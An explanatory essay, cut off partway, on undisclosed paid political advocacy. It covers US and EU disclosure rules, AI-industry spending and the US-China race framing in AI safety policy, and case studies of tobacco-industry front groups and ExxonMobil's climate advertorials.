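# Undisclosed industry advocacy and the AI race argument in safety policy

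## What undisclosed advocacy is and how its effects can be tested

Undisclosed advocacy is political persuasion whose audience does not learn who paid for it. For example, in the summer of 2025, a few hours before the US House of Representatives voted on President Trump's tax and spending bill, the right-wing social media personality Dominick McGee posted an attack on Barack Obama for opposing the bill. The post began with "BREAKING" and drew 1.3 million views on X. The payment became public only in January 2026, when McGee launched a website with a price list. The Miami Herald reported that he included the post there among 11 "successful ad examples".

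Companies used older versions of this technique for decades before social media. Since 2025, AI companies, their investors and their critics have all begun spending heavily on political messages, some of which include the claim that the United States must beat China in AI. People disagree about whether hidden money is shaping that claim and whether the claim is weakening safety regulation.

### The channels

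A front group is an organisation that appears independent but takes its money or direction from an interest it does not name, such as a "consumers' alliance" funded by a single manufacturer. Astroturfing makes paid or fabricated support look like spontaneous public support. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a clear recent case. In spring 2026, a woman who lived in Missouri posted dozens of videos promoting Tom Steyer, the billionaire then running for governor of California. Weeks later, she used a different account to complain about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and back a Senate candidate there, and then appeared on a third account that dealt with Wisconsin. She worked through SideShift, a company that pays little-known people small sums to post in bulk. The reporters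 found at least 87 people on its books who had posted for one of three campaigns, mostly without mentioning money.

Sponsored content, also called native advertising, is paid material made to look like the editorial content around it, such as a newspaper advertisement laid out as an article. On social media, the nearest equivalent is a creator, or influencer, who is paid to deliver a message to followers. The Integrity Institute's *Defining Online Paid Content* counts gifts, access and opportunities as payment, as well as cash.

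Super PACs and dark-money groups supply much of the money. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It must report its donors, though the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not always appear. A dark-money group is a nonprofit, usually a 501(c)(4) (named after a section of the tax code), that may spend on politics without naming its donors. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit but may not name the nonprofit's own donors.

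The AI industry has one of each. Leading the Future is a super PAC that announced it had raised $100 million for the 2026 elections. Its offshoot, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that planned to spend eight figures on issue advertising, and Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* noted that it does not have to disclose its donors. Build American AI is not strictly a front group, because reporters knew from the start which industry was behind it, but the public cannot see which donors gave or how much.

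Lobbying is a separate activity, regulated by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act covers communications with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive branch officials on a client's behalf. A person counts as a lobbyist only if a client pays for the work, the work includes more than one such contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time spent on that client over three months. Those who meet the test must register, and anyone can look them up. The Act doesn't cover persuading the public to put pressure on Congress, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* called "grassroots lobbying" and described as "generally unregulated". A company that pays for a thousand apparently ordinary people to make a demand of a senator may therefore leave no public record, while sending a registered lobbyist to make the same demand would leave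 one. Open lobbying can be more powerful, but the senator knows whose interest the lobbyist represents and can discount the argument accordingly.

### What US law requires, and where it stops

Congress wrote disclosure rules for particular kinds of transaction, so a payment that fits none of them can stay private. Election law is the strictest. Committees must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and advertisements on television, in print and on most of the internet must state who paid for them. The FEC extended the advertising requirement to newer online media in a rule that took its final form in January 2024. Under that rule, *Technological Modernization* (2024), a message counts as "promoted for a fee" when someone pays a website, device, application or advertising platform to spread it. The FEC wrote in its explanation of the rule that this definition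 does not apply where "an individual is paid to create or share political content". The Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to reverse that position in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025).

The exemption dates from 2006, when the FEC had bloggers in mind. The FEC reasoned that campaigns already reported such payments, and agreed with a commenter that asking more of bloggers "would not be fair". The Campaign Legal Center, an election law nonprofit, responded that the reports no longer show who received the money, because campaigns mostly pay agencies, which then pay the creators. The 2024 Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million in "digital consulting" to one influencer marketing firm, but the entry doesn't show which posts the money paid for.

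Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires creators to label posts that a company has paid for, typically with a tag such as #ad, but a spokesperson told CNN (2024) that its rules can reach only "commerce". The rules therefore cover a paid post praising a toothpaste, but not one praising a candidate for Congress.

A few states have gone further, though reporters disagree about how many. In August 2026, Austin (2026) counted two, California and Texas, in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters*. The New York Times counted four and noted that their rules cover only state and local races. California has required disclosure since 2023 and in September 2026 added fines of up to $5,000 a post. The law applies only when a campaign committee pays for a post supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot measure (Stan, 2026, *California will fine paid political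 posts $5,000*). Federal proposals are also limited by who pays. The *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Adam Schiff of California, covers communications that a political committee pays for, and a House bill from Mark Takano covers payments from candidates and committees.

That limit is the most important one for AI policy. In a month with no election, a nonprofit that is not a political committee could pay a creator to argue that Congress should override state AI laws. Neither California's law nor either of the federal bills would require anyone to tell viewers about the payment.

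Enforcement has been weak even where rules exist. The FEC needs four members to pursue penalties, and it had two for most of the 2026 campaign. By December 7, 2026, when the Senate was due to vote on two nominees who would restore the quorum, the agency had gone 19 months without one. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. Platform rules can also discourage disclosure. TikTok bans paid political content, so a post that is honestly labeled risks removal. One creator told the Times that he and a California campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments for this reason. Several such disclosures ended up in a hidden section that few viewers would open.

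### The European rule

The European Union's rules are much broader. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 10, 2025, and covers political advertising at EU, national and local level, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Each advertisement carries a label, and a transparency notice gives the sponsor, the amount paid and any targeting techniques, according to *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The rules cover every medium, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes that they apply to advertisements shown in the EU wherever the sponsor is based.

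EU rules differ from US practice most in what counts as political. According to Johansson's summary for advertisers, *EU Legislation "Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising" (TTPA)*, the label must identify the election, referendum or "legislative or regulatory process" concerned. A paid campaign about a pending AI bill would therefore need a label in the EU, while a nonprofit in the US could run the same campaign through paid creators without one. The EU rule gives the audience the payer's name but does not determine how they use that information.

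### Race framing

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. The heads of Leading the Future used a mild form of it while arguing for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. When they announced Build American AI, they promised to challenge groups "trying to undermine the nation's ability to lead". Build American AI has since paid creators to warn about China.

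People who accept the race frame, and agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, can still support opposite policies. One person might want tighter export controls, the government limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, because chips are what Chinese developers lack. Another might want to sell them the chips, because developers who build on American hardware stay dependent on it and their money pays for the next generation. People also disagree about safety rules. Some say the rules slow American companies down, while others say the leading country needs them most because it has the most to lose from a stolen or uncontrollable model.

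The race argument alone is poor evidence of who is paying, because many people believe it without being paid and companies with opposed interests can all use it. It is more useful to look at which policy the argument is used to support and who gains from that policy.

### Five questions for judging a case

Reports of secret payments often slide from the payment to its supposed effect. Five questions keep the steps apart:

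1. Who paid?
2. What was hidden, and from whom?
3. Did the payment change the message?
4. Did the message change minds?
5. Did policy change as a result?

A firm answer to one of them gives no answer to the next, because each calls for a different kind of evidence.

Identifying the payer depends on records. Steyer's campaign hired the firm Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid the left-wing creator Josh Greene through his agency. Reporters could trace these payments because California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors. Federal law has no such requirement, so in national politics the evidence is usually a leaked contract, an email, or a creator's own sales pitch, like McGee's.

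Paid advocacy can be concealed to different degrees. Shaka Smith, a Los Angeles creator whom Steyer's campaign paid, opened his video with "This is an ad". Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, planned to let creators decide what to share about payment. Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that offered creators $8,000 a month, reportedly forbade them by contract to reveal the arrangement. In June 2026 an agency emailed Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, offering paid work on videos about rising costs. Only when Boyle asked who was behind the offer did she learn that it was Majority Forward, a Democratic dark-money group, and that the videos would not mention it. Majority Forward said that the email only explained FEC rules, which it had followed in full. That may well be right, so whether advocacy is hidden and whether it is illegal should be treated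 as separate questions.

Many creators are willing to conceal payment for advocacy. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, invented a consulting firm and emailed 60 political creators an offer of up to $2,000 for a video supporting a congressional candidate's positions, on condition that they keep the payment secret. Twenty-one expressed interest without objecting to the condition and five declined, according to an account quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). The test did not establish whether any of the 21 would say something they did not believe, and none of them had posted anything yet.

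It is harder to establish whether money changes the message, because a donor may simply fund people who already agree. Suppose 30 of 100 commentators favour a policy, and a donor pays 10 of those 30. All 10 funded commentators then support the policy, compared with 20 of the other 90 (22%), even though nobody has changed their mind. Greene describes his own work this way, saying that he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway. This is hard to check, since he had been critical of Steyer before coming to see him as the most viable candidate. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026), in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy*, accept that payment and genuine belief "can and often do coexist".

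Better evidence would be a script the payer wrote, a change in what someone said after being paid, or a comparison with similar people who weren't paid. The SideShift videos come close to the first kind, since a woman in Missouri had no reason to complain about prices "here in Michigan". Funding can also do harm when the payer only selects people who already agree. It may let those 10 commentators publish daily while the 70 who disagree or don't care publish when they have time, which would tilt public debate toward the payer's view even though every speaker is sincere. The same reasoning applies to a chipmaker's grant to a think tank and a philanthropist's grant to an AI safety group.

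McGee's 1.3 million views measure reach, not persuasion. Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, cites a study of Germany's 2021 election in which 6% of voters credited influencer content with helping them decide, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. Weber also cites stronger evidence, based on votes, from research on the 2019 European Parliament elections that linked one creator's attacks to measurable losses for a party. Neither result isolates the effect of hiding a payment. To do that, researchers need to show the same message to comparable groups with and without the payer's name, as some have done with oil companies' sponsored articles. There is at least a plausible motive for hiding payments, since 48% of respondents in a July 2026 Rainey Center survey said campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates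 even with disclosure.

In most cases, the link to policy is the weakest. The House passed the tax bill hours after McGee's post, but party leaders and the president were also pushing for it after months of negotiation, so no one would seriously credit the post with the result. The effects of larger campaigns are also hard to isolate, though the difficulty is less obvious. The Congressional Research Service's review of lobbying law found that some academic studies report a positive, sometimes strong, correlation between policy influence and spending on advertising, grassroots campaigns and contributions, while others judge such signals to be of "modest value". Even a strong correlation may not mean that the spending changed policy, since groups may spend where they already expect to win. A persuasive case needs a legislator who switched positions, a clause that moved from a funder's draft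 into a bill, or a comparison between places where the money was spent and similar places where it was not.

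## Tobacco: paid research and front groups

US cigarette makers' campaign against the evidence on smoking is the best documented case of undisclosed advocacy because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. For most of the campaign's roughly 50 years, outsiders could see the research, the experts and the smokers' groups but could only guess who had paid for them and why.

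### The "open question"

In 1953, as studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer began to alarm smokers, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a joint response and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. They agreed that none of them would advertise its brand as safer. The appeals court ruling *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) quotes the firm's planning memo, under which nobody was to claim that a filter or anything else "makes a given brand less likely to cause you-know-what".

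On January 4, 1954, the companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It said that nobody had proved cigarettes caused lung cancer, that cigarettes were not harmful to health, and that more research was needed. The industry kept to this "open question" position for more than 40 years.

The companies signed the advertisement, so readers knew its source and could allow for it. Funding research let the companies make their case less openly. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, the head of the public relations firm, persuaded the executives to fund science instead of avoiding it, and to use the money to amplify researchers who already doubted the link. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later dropped "industry" from its name and became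 the Council for Tobacco Research. The Tobacco Institute, an openly identified trade association, was founded in 1958 and handled much of the press and political work. Company executives sat on both boards.

Besides its ordinary grants, the council paid for "special projects". The D.C. Circuit said these were meant to produce favourable results and witnesses who could testify for the companies in court. Company lawyers helped to run these projects and also managed separate "special accounts" that funded scientists. Kessler (2006) gives the details in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial court's opinion in the same case.

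Evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful made scientists who appeared independent more valuable to tobacco companies. The companies could tell smokers that smoking was a personal choice, but waiters and office workers had not chosen to breathe other people's smoke, so governments had a much stronger reason to ban smoking indoors. Internal papers show that the companies thought public opinion on secondhand smoke could decide the industry's survival. They also worried that their own research might produce unfavourable results. In 1988 they created the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded and coordinated secondhand smoke studies with what the court called the appearance of independence.

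### How the money reached an independent voice

*A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* traces the industry's international consultants programme, which ran from 1989 to 1999, in five countries. Tobacco companies sent money to Covington and Burling, a Washington law firm, which paid consultancy fees to local researchers. The companies then encouraged those researchers to seek assignments from government bodies, which gave them a credential unrelated to tobacco. Media tours, newspaper columns and conferences spread their claims, including that outdoor pollution mattered more than indoor smoke and that ventilation could solve the problem. An official who heard this advice would have seen an academic who had done government work, and would have had no easy way to trace the fee through the law firm to a cigarette maker.

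The tobacco companies used lawyers deliberately. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, describes a company strategy for regional teams of "independent" experts, overseen by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. Using a law firm hid the client and gave the companies a reason to claim that the correspondence was legally privileged.

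Sometimes the companies wrote the research as well as funding it. In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published two versions of a report, edited by the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn, which concluded that advertising bans had not significantly reduced smoking. The Tobacco Institute helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress and the press. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used company documents and court testimony to show that British American Tobacco had written both versions. Publishing them under the names of a professor and an advertising association hid the cigarette company's role from Congress.

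The Institute also paid for expertise outside science. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people whom employers wrongly treat as disabled, and the Institute wanted employers to believe that this could cover smokers they refused to hire. *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* describes the Institute's 1992 plan, which set aside $100,000 for an employment law expert named Fox to give seminars and write, and another $100,000 for media tours and briefings. The plan specified "perceived" disability because arguing that smokers were actually disabled would have meant accepting that they were addicted.

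Front groups made the tobacco industry appear to have public support. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller built the National Smokers Alliance for Philip Morris, according to *Corporate practices and health*. The group did not have to invent its members' opinions, since many smokers resented smoking bans, but its name and public face suggested that smokers had organised it themselves.

The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition had a less obvious connection with tobacco. Another public relations firm, APCO Associates, set it up for Philip Morris in 1993, soon after the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. The coalition campaigned against "junk science" in general and took up disputes over other products, so criticism of the EPA's tobacco report looked like part of a wider concern about standards. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity*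 describes this kind of work as part of an industry "sound science" programme that hired respected academics and tried to change what counted as scientific proof. The programme benefited because a demand for better evidence sounds reasonable, and many scientists would agree with it without knowing which finding the sponsor wanted to block.

### Counting the reviews

These cases show that the companies paid for particular voices, but not how much of the scientific literature came from those voices. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, tried to measure this in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for English-language articles, published from 1980 to 1995, that reviewed the evidence on passive smoking and health, and found 106.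 Trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study's hypotheses were. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the industry if they knew that the author had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with industry affiliations wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The odds of concluding "not harmful" were about 94 times higher for affiliated authors (29 to 2, compared with 10 to 65). After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, Barnes and Bero put the odds ratio at 88.4, and none of those other factors predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two affiliated reviews reached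 the opposite conclusion, but even the lower end indicates an extremely strong association.

It still does not prove that the money changed what anyone wrote, because the companies may have picked sincere doubters, much as Hill had advised. An author's affiliation also cannot show that a conclusion is false, since that depends on the evidence about smoke. Ten reviews with no known industry tie denied harm. Some of their authors may have had ties that Barnes and Bero could not discover, which would make the true gap even larger, but independent experts did disagree. As late as 2003, the Bristol epidemiologist Davey Smith wrote in *Effect of passive smoking on health* that the impact of secondhand smoke "remains under dispute".

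A study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from lung cancer or heart disease. The Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for the last stage of the work, which the paper disclosed. Anti-smoking campaigners still cited the study in the racketeering case against the tobacco companies as part of an industry conspiracy. One of the two researchers objected in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Much of what we’ve been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (2024) that they had long records in public health and had printed a 200-word declaration about the industry's lack of involvement. The complaint has some force, because readers can judge a study when its funder is declared, and treating every funded scientist as a conspirator assumes what needs to be proved.

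The affiliated reviews raised the share of reviews in the count that denied harm from 13% to 37%, so a reporter or a legislator's aide who sampled the literature would have met a much more evenly divided field. Some affiliated authors would have published anyway, so the effect of the money may have been smaller than the difference between those figures. Most readers also could not correct for the industry's influence. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* noted that three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded the research. In one case outside the count, Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised a book for not revealing that its author, P. N. Lee, was a consultant to the industry. The book argued that passive smoking was harmless.

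### The racketeering case

The US government sued the companies in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime that also allows civil suits. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease and that nicotine is addictive, while promoting "light" cigarettes as healthier and suppressing research that contradicted them. The acts of fraud included letters that arranged money for the council's special projects.

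Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less dangerous cigarettes. She also found that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease before the Surgeon General's 1964 report, which makes the Frank Statement easier to defend than the denials that followed the report.

The internal documents mattered most as evidence of intent, because a false statement is fraud only if the speaker means to deceive. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television that cigarettes were no hazard to pregnant women or their babies. Published research already indicated that he was probably wrong, but only company records could show that his own head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, warned its president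 in writing that the industry might face a finding that it was "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that executives there discussed how to respond to the evidence on disease and did not challenge its validity.

Like Cullman's television audience, observers of other campaigns can compare a claim with the evidence and sometimes trace a payment, but they can almost never read the memo that explains the payment's purpose. Even in tobacco, the record came late and incomplete. Researchers published the first study of internal industry documents in 1995, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states required the companies to release many more. During the federal case, Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 senior executives had violated her order to preserve documents, according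 to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

The companies maintained that the court was punishing them for taking one side in a public debate. R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, argued that the companies' denials about secondhand smoke were opinions, shared by reputable scientists, on a live scientific dispute. It pointed out that only 5 of the 451 public statements at issue, leaving aside those about "light" cigarettes, came from product advertisements, and that many of the rest responded to regulators or were part of political argument. It also objected that the government had relied on each company's "collective knowledge" and had told the court it would not try to prove that any particular speaker knew a statement was false.

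The appeals judges had already rejected that last argument. They agreed that a company's intent depends on particular employees, but held that Kessler could infer what chief executives and research directors knew from their positions and from decades of internal research. That inference is strong for smoking itself, but the record on secondhand smoke is thinner. The Tobacco Institute publicly attacked a 1981 study for a statistical error after industry consultants had advised that there was no error and that the study was correct. A critique in the libertarian magazine Reason argued that this does not show executives privately believed that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. That is fair, but misrepresenting the consultants' advice was dishonest whatever the executives believed about secondhand smoke.

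The free speech argument matters well beyond tobacco. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, the First Amendment protects attempts to persuade government, and the companies noted that the original case involved a publicity campaign that passed off biased research as independent. The appeals court replied that the doctrine does not cover deliberate misrepresentation. But Kessler had excluded six alleged acts on First Amendment grounds. She held the companies liable for defrauding smokers, so her ruling gives little support to the idea that hiding the sponsor of a political argument is illegal in itself.

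The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The penalties were light, partly because an earlier appeals decision had barred Kessler from making the companies give up past profits. She banned them from recreating the research council, the Tobacco Institute or the Center for Indoor Air Research, all of which the 1998 settlement had already closed, and ordered them to publish corrections. The companies fought over the wording for years, and in 2015 won the removal of a statement that they had "deliberately deceived" the public. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* records that the corrections ran in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after the judgment.

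### Effects on particular rules

Kessler did not need to decide whether the campaign had changed any regulation, because the fraud laws apply to a scheme whether or not it succeeds. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific conferences, states that industry disinformation significantly delayed action on tobacco's harm. That is plausible given how long the denials lasted, but the evidence of its effect on individual rules is uneven.

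The fullest US example concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which in 1994 proposed to restrict smoking in almost every workplace. In the "16 Cities Study", volunteers wore air samplers at work and at home. Richard Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, reported from company documents that R.J. Reynolds had originated the study and substantially controlled it, as part of an industry plan to block any OSHA standard. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. This lowered the average exposure at work and let the industry argue that homes were the larger source. When Barnes and colleagues separated the two groups, they concluded that smoke-free workplaces would halve total exposure for people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others.

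OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001. The industry had shaped evidence to stop the rule, and it got the result it wanted. It is less certain that the study caused the withdrawal, since the companies also fought the proposal openly and OSHA's stated reason was that states, cities and employers had already acted. States and cities continued to act without a federal rule. In a December 2002 statement, *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids listed new agreements on workplace bans in Boston and New York, a ban that 71% of Florida voters had backed, and a law in Delaware. If the industry's campaign delayed protection, workers in states without their own laws waited longest.

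Katherine Smith and colleagues studied more than 700 British American Tobacco documents and interviewed European policymakers and lobbyists. According to a summary of their work in the journal editorial *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010), the company helped shape the framework that the European Union uses to assess policy options, in a way that favoured business interests over public health. The interviews make this stronger evidence than company documents alone. Such a change can affect more rules and last longer than defeating one regulation, because later proposals have to pass through the same procedure.

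In Massachusetts, Philip Morris opposed a plan to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company used polling to learn which other industries it could most effectively draw into the dispute, then worked through trade associations and businesses to make the opposition look local and broad. In 2002, after public litigation, a federal appeals court struck down the state's disclosure law because it would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. Anyone who knew only about the hidden campaign and the law's defeat would probably have wrongly concluded that the campaign caused it.

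Even internal documents that are reliable on intent can mislead about effects in another way. In 1992 Fox reported to the Tobacco Institute that the disabilities law was still deterring companies from refusing to hire smokers, and that a client with more than 70,000 employees had just reversed its policy against hiring them. The policy was unpublished, so the story is difficult to check, and Fox had an obvious reason to tell the Institute that its spending was effective.

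## Oil: paid editorials and sponsored articles

Mobil, the American oil company that merged with Exxon in 1999, put its name on its best-known political messages. In October 1970 it began paying The New York Times to print its views on the op-ed page, which faces the editorials and carries articles by outside contributors. Brunswick Group, a public relations firm, describes an early example as 11 paragraphs under a bold title, with a large Mobil logo beneath them as the only sign that it was an advertisement. Such pieces became known as advertorials. Readers who noticed the logo knew who had paid, unlike readers of the tobacco industry's consultants. The main dispute about the oil companies is whether what they told newspaper readers about climate change contradicted their own scientists' work.

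### Mobil on the op-ed page

In an internal history of its public affairs work, Mobil (1981) explained why it chose newspapers. Rawleigh Warner, the chairman, thought letters to the editor were useless against a hostile headline, and CBS refused to sell airtime for opinions on controversial issues. The op-ed page was required reading for legislators, journalists and business executives. Mobil, and later ExxonMobil, bought space there every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) puts the discounted price at roughly $31,000 per advertisement in 2016 dollars, or about $1.6 million a year.

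Herbert Schmertz, the Mobil vice president who ran the programme, said in a 1991 interview that the company organised everything "as if it was one big political campaign" to win on public policy. The Nation's *Why Are 'The New York Times' and 'The Washington Post' Producing Ads* published parts of the interview, which also covered Mobil's sponsorship of *Masterpiece Theatre* on public television. Viewers knew that Mobil helped to pay for the series, but were less likely to know that Schmertz had approval over scripts and casting, which he confirmed in the interview. For other programmes that Mobil funded, he chose journalists as hosts because he thought audiences found them more credible than actors.

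### ExxonMobil's papers and its advertisements

In 2015 journalists reported on internal Exxon documents about climate change, many of them from the late 1970s and early 1980s. ExxonMobil said that the reporters had picked out misleading passages. It published some of the documents and a list of its scientists' publications, and challenged people to read them all. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, of Harvard's history of science department, read them and compared them with the company's climate advertorials in the Times.

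They assembled 187 documents and coded whether passages in each acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people. They then gave each document an overall position: acknowledgement, doubt, a mixture, or no position. They also coded whether the documents treated warming as serious and whether they doubted it could be solved. One of the two coded all the documents, and both independently coded a sample of 36. They agreed on 89% of the overall positions on whether warming was real and human-caused.

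Supran and Oreskes treated doubt that warming was happening as reasonable up to 1990, and doubt that people were causing it as reasonable up to 1995. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

| Type of document | Dates | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
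| Internal papers | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Times advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Nine of those ran in 1997, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions.

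The figure for internal papers needs more care than the others because all but two of these papers date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, so the rule on reasonable doubt affects nearly all of them. Without the rule, the share that simply acknowledged human-caused warming falls from 80% to 17%, while 61% are mixed and 22% express doubt. A 1982 Exxon briefing was typical. It estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C, but said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Exxon's staff therefore knew what mainstream scientists knew, including how much was still uncertain, and had no proof that outsiders lacked.

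The comparison with peer-reviewed work is stronger because many of those papers appeared in the same years as the advertorials. But it is weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed than the number of papers suggests, because one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 72% of them. A paper could also count as acknowledging human-caused warming just by assuming that greenhouse gases cause it.

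The most damaging evidence comes from individual documents. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, that rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later Mobil wrote in a Times advertorial that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this use of it "very misleading" because one patch of ocean could not represent the planet.

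Some 64% of the advertorials cast doubt on whether climate change could be solved at an acceptable cost, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. One advertorial called the Kyoto treaty "economy-wrecking". The difference in these percentages is weaker evidence of deception, because whether a treaty costs too much is partly a political judgement and a company is entitled to argue its side. None of the advertorials mentioned that climate policy might leave fossil fuel reserves unusable, though 24 of the other documents did.

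Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public, but they rejected the popular claim that the company had suppressed its climate research, since its scientists had published a good deal of it. Their papers were technical, however, with a median of 21 citations, while the Times had millions of readers. The study compares texts, so it can show that the advertisements were misleading but not how many people believed them.

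### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, gave the company's response in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), published in the same journal as the study. He objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available Times advertorials. He also argued that they had failed to distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. By that argument, it would be unfair to accuse one organisation of saying two different things when the research was Exxon's and the advertisements were Mobil's.

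Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that no more than 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so most of the missing ones were irrelevant. They had learned of other relevant ones since 2017, and they coded 1,448 advertisements for an addendum, reporting that the larger collection strengthened their conclusion. This answers the sampling complaint fairly well.

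The complaint about the two companies is more serious. Supran and Oreskes replied that they had attributed each advertorial to the company that ran it, and that Mobil had its own knowledge of the science. They cited a 1983 Mobil status report warning that burning fossil fuels could raise global temperatures and that the government might respond by restricting fuel use. The report also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty", so it shows only that Mobil was aware of the risk. The 1995 primer is better evidence against Mobil because it was written much closer in time to the advertisements and dealt directly with the contrarians' arguments.

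Swarup relied on a critical review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, of Cleveland State University, and said that she had written it at ExxonMobil's request. According to the reply, he didn't mention that the company had paid for the review, which it wanted for its defence against lawsuits. Readers of his comment could therefore see who employed him but not that Neuendorf had been paid. Supran and Oreskes disclosed that the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped to pay for their original study, so its readers could take that into account. Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity* reported that the fund also supported a nonprofit that backs lawsuits against oil companies. Neither side's funding shows whether the study coded the documents correctly, which anyone can check by reading them.

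### Articles from the newspaper's own studio

ExxonMobil's later messages relied less on doubt. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), a computer-assisted analysis of 180 documents, found that the company's public language had overemphasised climate "risk" and consumer "demand" for energy. Mobil used to write its own advertorials, but news organisations now run studios that produce sponsored content for advertisers.

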